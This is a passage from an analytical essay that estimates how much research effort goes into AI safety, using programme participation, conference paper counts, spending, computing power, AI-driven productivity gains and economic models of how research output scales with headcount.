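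Leech's other lists show that the headcount depends heavily on which group is counted. A Google Group for people interested in AI safety had 400 members, nearly all of them junior, while a review of the research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. Membership of a mailing list is evidence of interest, but little evidence of how many hours someone works on AI safety.

For a second estimate, Leech started with everyone in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good, and applied three filters:

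FTE = members × share interested in AI risk × share doing direct work × average share of time spent on it.

Leech included the last filter because the field "has a lot of hobbyists". The method can cover people who never post anything, but it leaves out volunteers who have no connection with effective altruism. Errors in the three shares also multiply. If each share could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the result could be wrong by a factor of 3.4 if all the errors were in the same direction, and by about 2 in a more typical case.

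### Participation in research programmes

Training programmes are now a better source than forum posts because they publish participant numbers and expected hours. Only some of the largest programmes pay participants.

According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, the summer programme had 120 fellows, who committed to 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, with a few exceptions at 20 hours. That comes to 29 FTE. The fellows received a $15,000 stipend, and MATS says that about 75% continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Ninety people working full time for that long add another 45 to 90 FTE, so most of a cohort's research time comes after the summer programme. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* describes a similar arrangement, with a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000 and extensions of up to six months for about 70% of recent fellows.

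The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) runs part-time, remote projects that last three months and typically require 5 to 20 hours a week. SPAR told applicants on its 2025 website that it did not pay mentees. Kairos, which runs SPAR, reports 309 mentees on 80 projects in autumn 2025. Over 13 weeks, they would have contributed between 10 and 40 FTE-years of work, or about 25 at 12.5 hours a week. The spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects. If these averaged as many mentees per project as in the autumn, about 500 people would have taken part and contributed 16 to 65 FTE-years.

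AI Safety Camp is also online and lasts three months. Its *11th edition* page lists 27 public projects and an expected commitment of 10 hours a week from each collaborator. The best figure for participants comes from the ninth camp, which had 159 according to *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. At 10 hours a week, their work would come to about 10 FTE averaged over a year. Most of this work appears to be unpaid. The basic budget for the 12th camp covers organisers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing, although AI Safety Camp has also raised money for stipends for people on low incomes.

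Hackathons, where teams work on a problem for a few days, attract the most people and require the least time from each. By November 2025, Apart Research had counted over 5,000 participants at 45 hackathons. If each worked 20 hours, they put in 50 FTE over roughly three years, or 17 FTE a year. But they submitted only 485 reports, about one for every ten participants. The costs in AI Safety Colombia's *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* imply 33 participants and 11 reports at that event, or three people per report. If that ratio is typical, fewer than 1,500 of the 5,000 finished a project, and their work comes to about 5 FTE a year.

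### Separating research from training

An hour in one of these programmes is not always an hour of research. MATS fellows attend workshops and seminars, and in the largest group of MATS projects, fellows spend about the first week testing ideas before choosing one. SPAR does not require research experience, and many of its successful mentees had none.

Under the Frascati rules, the OECD counts master's students as research personnel only if someone pays them for research or if statisticians can reliably separate their research from their tuition. By that standard, a reading course adds nothing to current research effort, while a supervised project adds the hours spent on the project itself. In AI safety, payment is a poor test of whether someone is doing research, because a stipend can pay for weeks of learning and an unpaid mentee can produce a useful experiment. Beginners also tend to produce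 less per hour, but the quality weight should account for that. An analyst who also reduced their hours would apply the same discount twice.

A count of this year's hours leaves out some of the value of training, because some participants later become full-time researchers. MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Those people should already appear in organisations' staff counts, so adding a programme's alumni to those counts would count many of them twice.

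### Dropouts, overlaps and mentors' time

These estimates use the hours that programmes ask for, but people who leave early work fewer. The research group EleutherAI accepted 142 people into a volunteer summer programme, and 99 were still active at the end. Participants worked 85% of the planned hours if the other 43 left at a steady rate, or closer to 70% if they all left in the first week. The organisers thought their retention was surprisingly good, so other volunteer programmes may lose more people. Paid full-time fellows probably drop out less often.

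Published participant numbers for the same event can also differ. An earlier post from AI Safety Camp gave 130 participants on 26 projects for the ninth camp, while the later figure was 159. Adding one leader per project would bring 130 to 156, so the later figure may include the leaders.

People who join several programmes inflate a head count but don't necessarily inflate FTE. Someone who spends 130 hours at AI Safety Camp and another 130 at SPAR has worked 260 hours. The FTE total is too high only if both programmes record the same hours, for example when a team takes one project through both. SPAR allows people to join more than one of its own projects and checks with anyone whose commitments exceed 30 hours a week. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* follows more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, and its dataset could show how often people move from one to another.

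SPAR's project counts by topic for spring 2026 add up to about 166, but the round had only about 130 projects, so some must fall under two topics. An analyst estimating the effort on a single topic would have to divide those projects' hours between their topics. Eleven of the projects are on biosecurity and may not belong in a count of AI safety work.

Mentors' time is harder to count. SPAR mentors commit 2 to 10 hours a week, so with one mentor per project, the spring round would have used between 1.7 and 8.5 FTE of their time. Many mentors have full-time research jobs, so a staff count already includes them, and adding their supervision would count it twice. Supervision may also replace some of their own research. In the worst case, mentors give up 8.5 FTE of research to support about 41 FTE of mentees' work, and the round increases that year's research only if a mentee produces at least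 a fifth as much per hour as a mentor. Less research is lost if mentors supervise in the evenings, and some do take part in a personal capacity. At MATS, fellows work full time and meet their mentors for at least an hour a week, which is at least one mentor hour for every 40 fellow hours.

### How much unpaid work adds to the total

Two SPAR rounds, one AI Safety Camp and a year of Apart's hackathons involve about 2,600 participants. Their combined effort, given below, is not adjusted for dropouts or training.

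| Unpaid or mostly unpaid programme | Participants per year | FTE per year |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR, autumn 2025 and spring 2026 | about 810 | 26–105 |
| AI Safety Camp | about 160 | 10 |
| Apart Research hackathons | about 1,700 | 5–17 |
| Total | about 2,600 | roughly 40–130 |

The total is 93 FTE, using the midpoint of the range for SPAR's hours and counting every hackathon participant. A single summer cohort of 120 MATS fellows supplies a similar amount, 74 to 119 FTE, including their extensions.

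Adding 93 FTE to McAleese's 2025 total of about 1,100 would lower the field's neglectedness score by 0.07 points. If returns are logarithmic, it would also lower the value of one more person by 8%. If dropouts remove 15% of the hours and half of the remaining hours are training, the addition shrinks to about 40 FTE. Counting all 2,600 participants as full-time researchers would lower the score by one point, so for these programmes that would be a worse mistake than leaving them out.

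The table omits people who work alone and never join a programme, and no survey has measured their hours. About 11,000 of them, each working five hours a week for 40 weeks, would double the 2025 total. A much smaller number could matter for a narrow problem. If 20 people work on it full time, 100 such volunteers would raise the effort by half.

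## Papers, money and computing power as measures of effort

Staff lists and programme records cover only the people someone has identified. Published papers, spending and computing power can reveal work by people who are not on any list. An analyst has to convert these measures into FTE to compare them with the earlier totals, and most of the error comes from that conversion.

### Counting papers

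Counts of papers can include academics who are missing from lists of safety organisations. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted the safety papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Silva mainly wanted to find out whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black communities, but the study also gives yearly totals for the field.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety's share |
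|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Four of the conferences cover machine learning or AI in general (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and three cover ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). Silva collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from their main tracks and used language models to sort them. A keyword search would have mixed papers on aligning an AI system's values with papers on aligning two images.

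In the first stage, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It was instructed to keep doubtful papers and found 3,172 safety candidates. In the second stage, another version of the model rated how central safety was to each candidate. Removing papers that treated safety as a side note left 2,182. Silva defined safety narrowly, as work to align, understand or protect very capable AI systems so that they do not pursue the wrong goals, help people do harm, escape human control or cause a catastrophe.

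To check the labels, Silva ran both stages again on samples of papers with Gemma 4, a model from a different family. The two models agreed on 98% of papers in the first stage and 85% in the second. Most candidates passed the second stage, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46 for that stage. One author then read the titles and abstracts of the papers on which the models disagreed, and sided with the original label in 29 of 34 second-stage cases. This review could not catch papers that both models got wrong.

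Errors in the second stage have little effect on the total. Skipping that stage would add 1.5 to 2 percentage points to safety's share, or about 300 to 400 papers in 2025. The choice of definition probably has a larger effect on the growth rate. The number of safety papers rose 38-fold in five years, roughly doubling each year. The conferences almost tripled in size, so safety's share rose 13-fold. Some of that rise may be relabelling. Silva's rules classify a paper on fooling an image classifier as reliability, but one on fooling a language model as safety. A researcher who switched from images to language between 2020 and 2025 would have entered the count while studying much the same question. Attacks on models and defences against them make up a quarter of the 2,182 papers.

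### Converting papers into person-years

The conversion multiplies three numbers:

person-years = papers × authors per paper × share of a year that each author spends on the paper.

If each of the 1,282 papers from 2025 has five authors who each spend a fifth of a year on it, each paper takes one person-year and the total is 1,282 person-years. Neither assumption comes from Silva's data. Four authors spending a tenth of a year each would give a total of about 510 person-years, and six spending three-tenths each would give about 2,300.

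A list of distinct authors would narrow that range. Under the simple formula, a professor named on twelve safety papers counts as 2.4 person-years, and the OECD's limit of one FTE per person would remove at least 1.4 of those. An analyst could also ask a sample of authors how they divided their time over the whole year. Asking only how long a published paper took would leave out failed projects.

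Papers also appear some time after the work they describe. If the number of papers doubles every year and the typical delay is six months, current effort is about 1.4 times the effort behind the latest papers.

Even so, 1,282 person-years is about twice the 629 technical FTE in McAleese's 2025 table. Staff at the listed organisations also publish at these conferences, so adding the two figures would count some people twice. The difference is consistent with the complaint that lists of organisations miss many academics. But the low conversion gives only 510 person-years, which is below McAleese's figure, so the evidence for a large shortfall depends on how accurate the guess about authors' time is.

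Paper counts can also measure accumulated work directly. The 2,182 papers from 2020 to 2025 are 1.7 times the 2025 total, and papers from before 2020 would add little. Cotton-Barratt's formula, with McAleese's 21% growth rate for staff, puts accumulated work at 5.8 times current annual effort. Relative to current effort, the staff-based estimate of accumulated work is therefore more than three times the paper-based one.

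For narrow problems, the choice of conferences can matter more than the rate used to convert papers into person-years. Silva found only 28 papers in six years on four topics combined: controlling models that may have harmful goals, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. At one person-year per paper, that is less than five FTE a year. The true figure is almost certainly higher, because Silva left out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which are natural places to publish tests of dangerous capabilities. Silva also gave each paper a single main topic, so an interpretability paper partly about deception might not be counted under deception.

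### Unpublished work at companies

Companies publish only some of their research. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They looked through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They corrected their first version in September 2024 because a mistake in the search code had left out relevant papers.

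Eighty papers in 31 months is about 31 a year, or 31 FTE by the same conversion. McAleese's 2025 table lists 85 technical FTE at these three companies. Growth explains part of the gap, since the middle of the review period was more than two years before his count. Shrinking 85 by 21% a year gives about 54 FTE for the earlier date, so the papers would still account for less than three-fifths of the staff. Two plausible explanations for the rest are that a company paper takes more than one person-year and that much of the staff's work never becomes a paper.

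Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why companies might not publish. A method that makes a model safer can also make it more useful, and publishing would help competitors. Attackers could learn how to get around a defence, and foreign governments might benefit from the results. Sometimes researchers don't want to spend time writing a paper. The review also excludes work that companies share in other forms, and its rule about first authors would miss some joint papers led by university researchers.

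These reasons apply more strongly to some topics than to others. Interpretability research is relatively harmless to publish, whereas some research on robustness to attacks is safer to keep private. Comparing the two by number of papers would therefore overstate the effort on interpretability relative to robustness. The review found 19 papers on interpretability and 10 on robustness.

To judge what the papers missed, Delaney and colleagues asked how each kind of research would benefit each company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation and the usefulness of its products. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful, so companies have a commercial reason to work on it. This analysis suggests where unpublished effort is likely, but it cannot be used to measure that effort.

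Weak incentives can make a low paper count more convincing as evidence of little research. The review found few or no papers, and weak incentives for future work, in three areas: building deliberately misaligned models for study, preventing harm from interactions between AI systems, and designing systems that are safe from the start. A company is less likely to have a large hidden programme in these areas than in one with obvious commercial value. For company research in general, staff counts are a better basis for estimating effort than papers. An analyst could combine the two methods without double counting by using staff counts for companies and converting only papers with no company author into estimates of effort.

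### Converting money into researchers

Spending covers any work that someone pays for, whether or not it leads to a paper. The early totals for AI safety were small. Seb Farquhar estimated $9.09 million a year, and 80,000 Hours gave a figure of under $50 million. The conversion is

FTE = annual spending ÷ annual cost of one full-time researcher.

The 80,000 Hours neglectedness scale pairs 1,000 full-time staff with $100 million, or $100,000 per person. At that rate, Farquhar's total would pay for 91 people and the other total for fewer than 500. At $250,000 per person, which may be closer to the full cost of a researcher with an office and support staff, they would pay for 36 and fewer than 200.

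Both totals are now far too low. Adding a year's growth at 21% to McAleese's 2025 count gives about 1,300 FTE, which would cost roughly $130 million at $100,000 each or $670 million at $500,000 each. Spending on AI safety staff in 2026 was therefore probably in the hundreds of millions of dollars. This gives the field a score between about 4.3 and 5.8 on the funding side of the neglectedness scale, but it provides no new evidence about labour because the spending estimate was calculated from the number of staff.

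An independent total would have to come from grants, government budgets and company accounts. Company accounts are the hardest to use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes a financial filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Gan also reports that at least 73% of one leading AI company's spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. That share includes research to make models more capable, so it is only a very loose upper limit on the share spent on safety.

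Differences in pay distort the conversion further. MATS pays fellows $15,000 for 12 weeks, or about $62,500 for a full-time year. If a researcher at an AI company costs $500,000 a year, $10 million buys either 160 years of fellows' time or 20 years of company researchers' time. Dividing a combined budget by an average salary works only if the average reflects the actual mix of staff. Volunteers add almost nothing to spending, so an estimate based on it would barely count the hundreds of unpaid people in SPAR's projects.

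Some of this distortion may be worth accepting. Employers pay more for people they expect to produce more, so a total in dollars partly adjusts for ability, unlike a head count. But salaries at AI companies reflect the commercial value of a person's skills. Someone who could make a model train twice as efficiently can earn a very high salary even if they spend the year on safety work that others would do equally well.

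Spending on computing causes a different problem, because the formula counts it as researchers. A $10 million project that spends $6 million on computing has $4 million left for people, or 16 researchers at $250,000 each, but the formula would give 40. At a large company, the error could exceed the size of the field. Gan's main scenario assumes that a company uses 5% of its computing power for safety research. If that company spent $10 billion a year on computing, the safety share would cost $500 million. The formula would count this as 2,000 researchers, although none of the money would pay for staff.

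### Computing power as an input

Subtracting the computing bill solves this problem but leaves out the contribution of computing power, which lets researchers run more and larger experiments. A measure of effort should therefore give computing some weight, but it is hard to decide how much.

Gan's economic model treats computing power as the only input that a company divides between competing uses. The company splits it between research to make models more capable, research to make them safer, and services for customers. In the main scenario, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The pace of progress in capability is

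pace = φ × (x × K)^ε,

where K is the company's total computing power, x is the share for capability research, φ is how productive research is with the current models, and ε is an elasticity between 0 and 1. With ε at one-half, halving the share slows progress to 1/√2, or 71%, of its former pace. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the same equation, makes the converse point that quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace.

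The equation has no term for human researchers. The scenario begins when AI systems can already automate coding, and better models make research faster through φ. If AI did nearly all the work, computing power would be the natural unit of effort, because it would determine how many agents could run. An analyst studying a field that still depends on people needs a formula that includes both human researchers and computing power.

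Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one for AI research, from an organisation that works on reducing risks from advanced AI:

research pace = (speed of labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

Doubling a team's computing power multiplies its pace by 2^0.45, or 1.37. Without more computing power, everyone on the team would have to work 1.76 times as fast to achieve the same gain. Redwood Research considers exponents for labour from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, with the labour and computing exponents summing to 1. Over that range, doubling computing power is equivalent to everyone working between 1.35 and 5 times as fast. The exponents could be different for safety research, since the formula describes work on making models more capable and some safety topics need few experiments.

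Analysts also have to choose whether to measure the amount of computing power used for safety research or its share of the total. In Gan's scenario, total computing power doubles every six months, so if safety research keeps a constant 5% share, effort measured by amount quadruples in a year. Gan's model bases safety learning on the share. That makes sense if larger AI models need proportionally larger experiments, but it would understate progress on questions that researchers can settle with small models.

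The same choice affects how generous a company's promise looks. As Gan notes, OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. That amount is fixed. If a company's computing power tripled every year, it would be 81 times as large after four years, and 20% of the original amount would be about 0.25% of the new total.

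Outsiders can rarely find out how a company splits its computing power between safety and capability research. Gan explains that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder, because legitimate safety research can also make models more capable. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had planned to examine the split at Anthropic, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

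### How much AI agents speed up research

Head counts are a consistent measure of effort only if one person gets roughly the same amount done each year. This stops being true once AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, write much of the code and run many of the experiments. A team of ten can then do far more than it did two years earlier without hiring anyone.

The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. As Bot Mutiny reports, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main benchmark index gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95%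 range of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speed-up, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Readers cannot fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from this that METR had a stronger case than it could publish.

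A doubling of progress does not mean that AI has doubled the amount of labour. People are only one input to research, and research is only one source of better models, so AI must speed up people by more than it speeds up progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the result in three steps:

- Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If only the first has sped up, methods must be improving two to three times as fast.
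- Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace, the speed-up in labour has to keep growing, and it may now be about tenfold.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calls the last figure very uncertain. That figure is close to the twelvefold speed-up that some Anthropic staff report informally.

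Redwood Research's formula covers the first two steps with different numbers. It assumes that two-thirds of progress comes from better methods and one-third from more computing power for training. The table shows how much faster labour must have become to explain METR's main estimate and its lower alternative, if AI caused the whole speed-up.

| Speed-up in overall progress | Labour exponent 0.3 | Labour exponent 0.55 | Labour exponent 0.7 |
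|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 4.8 times | 2.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 2 times | 21 times | 5.3 times | 3.7 times |

So the same assessment is compatible with labour at Anthropic being from two to more than twenty times as fast. If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, the middle figure of 5.3 would fall to about 4.2.

Applying any of these factors to safety research assumes that they also hold there, but METR measured progress in capabilities, on tasks with clear answers. Agents may help just as much with a safety experiment that has a well-defined score, but much less when a researcher has to decide what an experiment should test, or whether a model that passed a test is safe.

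### Expressing agents' work in human years

Companies and researchers use phrases such as "four times more productive" for several different quantities. Redwood Research separates four of them:

- **Faster staff:** how much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, for the company to do equally well.
- **More staff:** how many times larger the workforce would have to be, with the same mix of skills and no AI.
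- **Time saved on current work:** how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI.
- **Share of work done by AI:** for example, the fraction of lines of code that AI wrote.

Making everyone four times as fast increases output more than hiring four times as many people, because a larger team spends time on coordination and some steps have to happen in order. Cotra makes the same point about the tenfold figure, which does not mean that each researcher has become a team of ten. Converting a speed-up into extra staff requires the output elasticity of headcount, which measures how strongly output responds to the number of researchers. If that elasticity is below one, a fourfold speed-up is equivalent to more than four times the staff.

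The easiest way to estimate these quantities is to ask people how much time AI saves them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast. When METR asked instead about the value of their work, the median increase was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. People use AI for many tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. For example, if an agent spends an hour charting a project's tasks and a person would have needed two days to make the same chart, the time saved is large, but the chart may be worth little.

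Answers like these can be badly wrong. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. A newer version of the experiment probably underestimates the speed-up, because it misses many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. METR (2026) found that more developers now refuse to do half of their work without AI, even when paid $50 an hour, and that 30% to 50% of those in the study held back some tasks that they did not want to do unaided.

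Another approach is to divide spending on AI by the cost of a researcher. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, a team that spends $1 million a year on agents would count as gaining four human years. An analyst can take the spending from an invoice, but it measures what the agents cost, not what they achieve. If the price of the same model halved, its contribution would appear to halve too. An analyst could instead estimate the cost of hiring people to do the agents' tasks, but that requires estimating how long people would take, which has the same problems as measuring time saved.

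Measures of output avoid some of these difficulties. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI tools, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to work out how much research the extra code represents. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, and AI did nothing for the rest of their work, the simplest model gives

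increase in a researcher's output = (increase in code)^β.

With β at one-half, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or 2.83, times as productive. Kwa then tested whether the answer depends on how easily code can replace other work. If it replaces other work poorly, researchers would have moved time away from coding, so coding would have to be about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. If it replaces other work well, they would have spent more time coding, and coding would have to be only about five times as fast. In both cases, a researcher's output rises by a factor of between 2.75 and 2.91, because the observed eightfold rise in code already reflects how researchers chose to use their time.

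Code quality is a greater source of error. A rough estimate from METR's earlier experiment is that AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function. If that is right, and AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the increase in output falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree. This is close to the 2.4 that Redwood Research's middle exponent gives for the lower of METR's two estimates, and about half of what it gives for the higher one. The agreement between two such different methods gives some support to a figure of 2 to 3 in mid-2026, though Anthropic's models had improved further by the time of METR's assessment.

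A team can appear several times larger under one method than under another. The table applies the figures above to a team of ten full-time researchers.

| Method | Evidence | Human years of work, including the team's own |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | Threefold speed-up in METR's survey | 30 |
| Value of work | Increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the same survey | 14–20 |
| Cost | $1 million spent on agents, at $250,000 per researcher | 14 |
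| Lines of code | Eightfold increase at Anthropic | 80 |
| Research output | Kwa's range, allowing for longer code | 18–21 |

Effective effort is meant to reflect how much useful work people do, so value and research output fit it best. An analyst can include the speed-up by multiplying each person's quality weight by it. The factor should differ between problems. Under Kwa's simple model, eight times as much code makes people 4.3 times as productive if they used to spend 70% of their time coding, but only 1.9 times as productive if they used to spend 30%. Two problems with equal numbers of staff could therefore differ more than twofold in effort because one involves more programming.

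Total effort can grow without making the next researcher less valuable. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit of effort is worth k/E, where E is the total and k is a constant. If AI agents double everyone's output, E doubles, but a newcomer with the same agents also contributes two units, so adding that person is worth as much as before. If E instead counts accumulated work, most of which people did without agents, the newcomer's value rises at first.

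AI agents that work without a researcher directing them add to the total effort but don't increase what a newcomer contributes. If a company runs enough of them on a problem to match the output of the 100 people already working on it, the total doubles and the value of the next person halves. Staff lists would not show this change, so an outsider could infer it only from how much computing power the company gave to the problem.

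## Studies of how output grows with the number of researchers

Adding up hours treats the six-hundredth researcher in a field as worth the same as the sixth. If researchers repeat each other's work, or if later arrivals are less able, a field that grows sixfold gets less than six times as much done. The output elasticity of headcount measures the shortfall. It is the percentage by which research output rises when the number of researchers rises by 1%. If the elasticity ε stays constant while a field grows from N₀ researchers to N, then

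output now ÷ output then = (N ÷ N₀)^ε.

At an elasticity of 0.5, growing from 100 to 400 researchers multiplies output by √4, or 2, so the 400 have an effective headcount of 200 researchers of the original standard. At 0.7 the effective headcount would be 264, and at 0.3 it would be 152. Wagner-Döbler found a square-root pattern among first-rate contributors to young fields, which gives 0.5 some support.

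An effective headcount depends on the size of the field at the start. If the same field had begun with 25 people and kept an elasticity of 0.5 throughout, its 400 researchers would count as 100 of the same standard as the original 25. The effective headcounts of two problems can be compared only if both use the same reference researcher.

### Why output grows more slowly than numbers

Economists often describe research with an equation for the yearly flow of new ideas:

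new ideas per year = constant × S^λ × A^φ.

S is the number of researchers weighted by ability, and A is the stock of existing knowledge. The equation allows for three causes of an elasticity below one:

- **Duplicated work.** If λ is below 1, doubling the number of equally able researchers less than doubles the number of new ideas, because some people repeat what others are doing.
- **Less able entrants.** If the best people join first, S grows more slowly than the head count.
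- **A harder problem.** If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder to find. If φ is positive, existing knowledge helps.

The quality weight should account only for a fall in ability. The same elasticity can imply very different values for adding one more researcher, depending on the cause. Suppose a field grew from 100 to 400 researchers but its output only doubled, and one cause explains the whole shortfall. With logarithmic returns, one more unit of effort is worth k/E, as before.

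| Only cause | Total effort E | Value of a newcomer as able as the first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Later entrants are less able | 200 | k/200 |
| Researchers duplicate each other's work | 200 | k/800 |
| The problem has become harder | 400 | k/400 |

If ability has fallen, an unusually good newcomer adds a full unit to a total of only 200. The typical next recruit adds a quarter of that, because going from 400 to 401 people raises the head count by 0.25% but output by only 0.125%, so that recruit is worth k/800. If duplication is the cause, the figures are the same, but able newcomers also add less unless they pick a question that nobody else is studying.

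If the problem has become harder, all 400 researchers are doing a full unit of work each. Logarithmic returns already assume that later work brings less progress, so an analyst who also cuts the 400 to 200 counts the difficulty twice. This gives k/800, or k/200 if the analyst forgets to discount the newcomer as well, instead of the correct k/400.

The table holds k fixed, which is reasonable if k comes from an expert's guess about the effect of doubling good work. If k comes from how fast the field progressed as its head count grew, it already reflects duplication and falling ability. In that case, dividing k by the unadjusted head count gives the right value for a typical newcomer, and adding an elasticity would apply the discount twice.

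### How much researchers duplicate each other's work

In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) argued that many models of economic growth wrongly predict that doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. The records of industrialised countries do not fit this prediction. In Jones's alternative, income per person grows in the long run at λ × population growth ÷ (1 − φ). More duplication (lower λ) and harder ideas (lower φ) both reduce this rate, so the long-run growth rate alone is not enough to distinguish them.

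Economists have not agreed on a value for λ. In their study of research productivity, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017; journal version 2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues note that one economist even considered values above 1, since researchers can benefit from having more colleagues. They use a λ of 1 and check their results with 3/4. With a λ of 3/4, the 400 researchers in the example would count as 283.

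They also expect duplication to be worse when a field grows suddenly. Research effort in the United States grew by 4.3% a year from the 1930s, slowly enough for people to spread out over new topics. Technical staff at the AI safety organisations on McAleese's lists tripled in three years, or about 44% a year. An estimate based on the US data could therefore understate duplication in AI safety. But members of a small field can more easily find out what everyone else is doing. Some repetition is also useful, because a second team that reruns a safety experiment may find that the first result was wrong.

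### Counting researchers by their wages

To measure research effort over many decades, Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by the average earnings of male graduates and called the result the effective number of researchers. The idea is that less able researchers earn less, so hiring them adds less to the total.

By this measure, American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth across the economy has been flat or falling. Progress per effective researcher fell by a factor of 41. In the best-known case, the effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. That estimate ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold depending on how much of each company's research is counted. For Intel alone the increase is 347-fold, because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. An analyst who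 judged the growth of AI safety research by one successful organisation would overstate it in the same way.

The wage adjustment may not correct for ability at all. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, point out that it can cancel itself out. If w is the pay for one unit of ability, then

spending ÷ average wage = (w × number × average ability) ÷ (w × average ability) = number.

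When researchers' average ability falls, their average wage falls too, so dividing research spending by that wage gives a plain head count. Bloom and colleagues divided by the wages of all male graduates instead, which would still account for the fall if other graduates' ability had stayed the same. But they acknowledge that the spread of university education may have lowered it. They got similar results when they divided by GDP per person. The wage-adjusted series grows about as fast as Ekerdt and Wu's simple count of researchers, but it should have grown more slowly if it had corrected for falling ability.

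The same problem affects estimates that divide an AI safety budget by the field's average salary. To keep the adjustment for ability, the analyst has to divide instead by the pay of a researcher of fixed ability.

### Whether later researchers are less able

Ekerdt and Wu estimated how the average ability of American researchers changed between 1960 and 2017. They defined researchers as graduates in science and engineering jobs who said research or development was their main activity at work. They used a national survey for the share of researchers in each occupation and census data for the size of each occupation. The number of researchers rose sixfold, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%.

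Ekerdt and Wu inferred researchers' ability from pay because nobody had measured it directly. Researchers who moved to other work had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people who are close to choosing other work are less able than the average researcher. Pay also became more unequal among graduates, as you would expect if universities had begun to admit a wider range of people. Ekerdt and Wu fitted a model in which people decide whether to go to college, and then whether to do research, based on their abilities and the rewards. In the version that best matches the data, researchers' average ability fell by 49%.

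Six times as many people with 51% of the ability supply about 3.1 times as much research labour, so falling ability gives an elasticity of 0.63 before any duplication of work. In another calculation, Ekerdt and Wu use growth of about 2.6% a year in the number of researchers, which compounds to slightly more than fourfold and gives an elasticity of 0.54.

The estimate assumes that the whole increase in pay inequality among graduates came from differences in ability. Ekerdt and Wu admit this and say that the resulting error could go in either direction. A revised version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, with data up to 2021, also finds that ability fell by half. In a supplement to the paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) add evidence that does not depend on pay:

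- Scientists and engineers from a youth survey begun in 1997 had lower scores on an aptitude test than those from a similar survey begun in 1979. Other workers' scores showed no such shift.
- Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s earned about 42% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year, the technology and the number of co-authors. Ekerdt and Wu warn that less experience could explain part of this gap.

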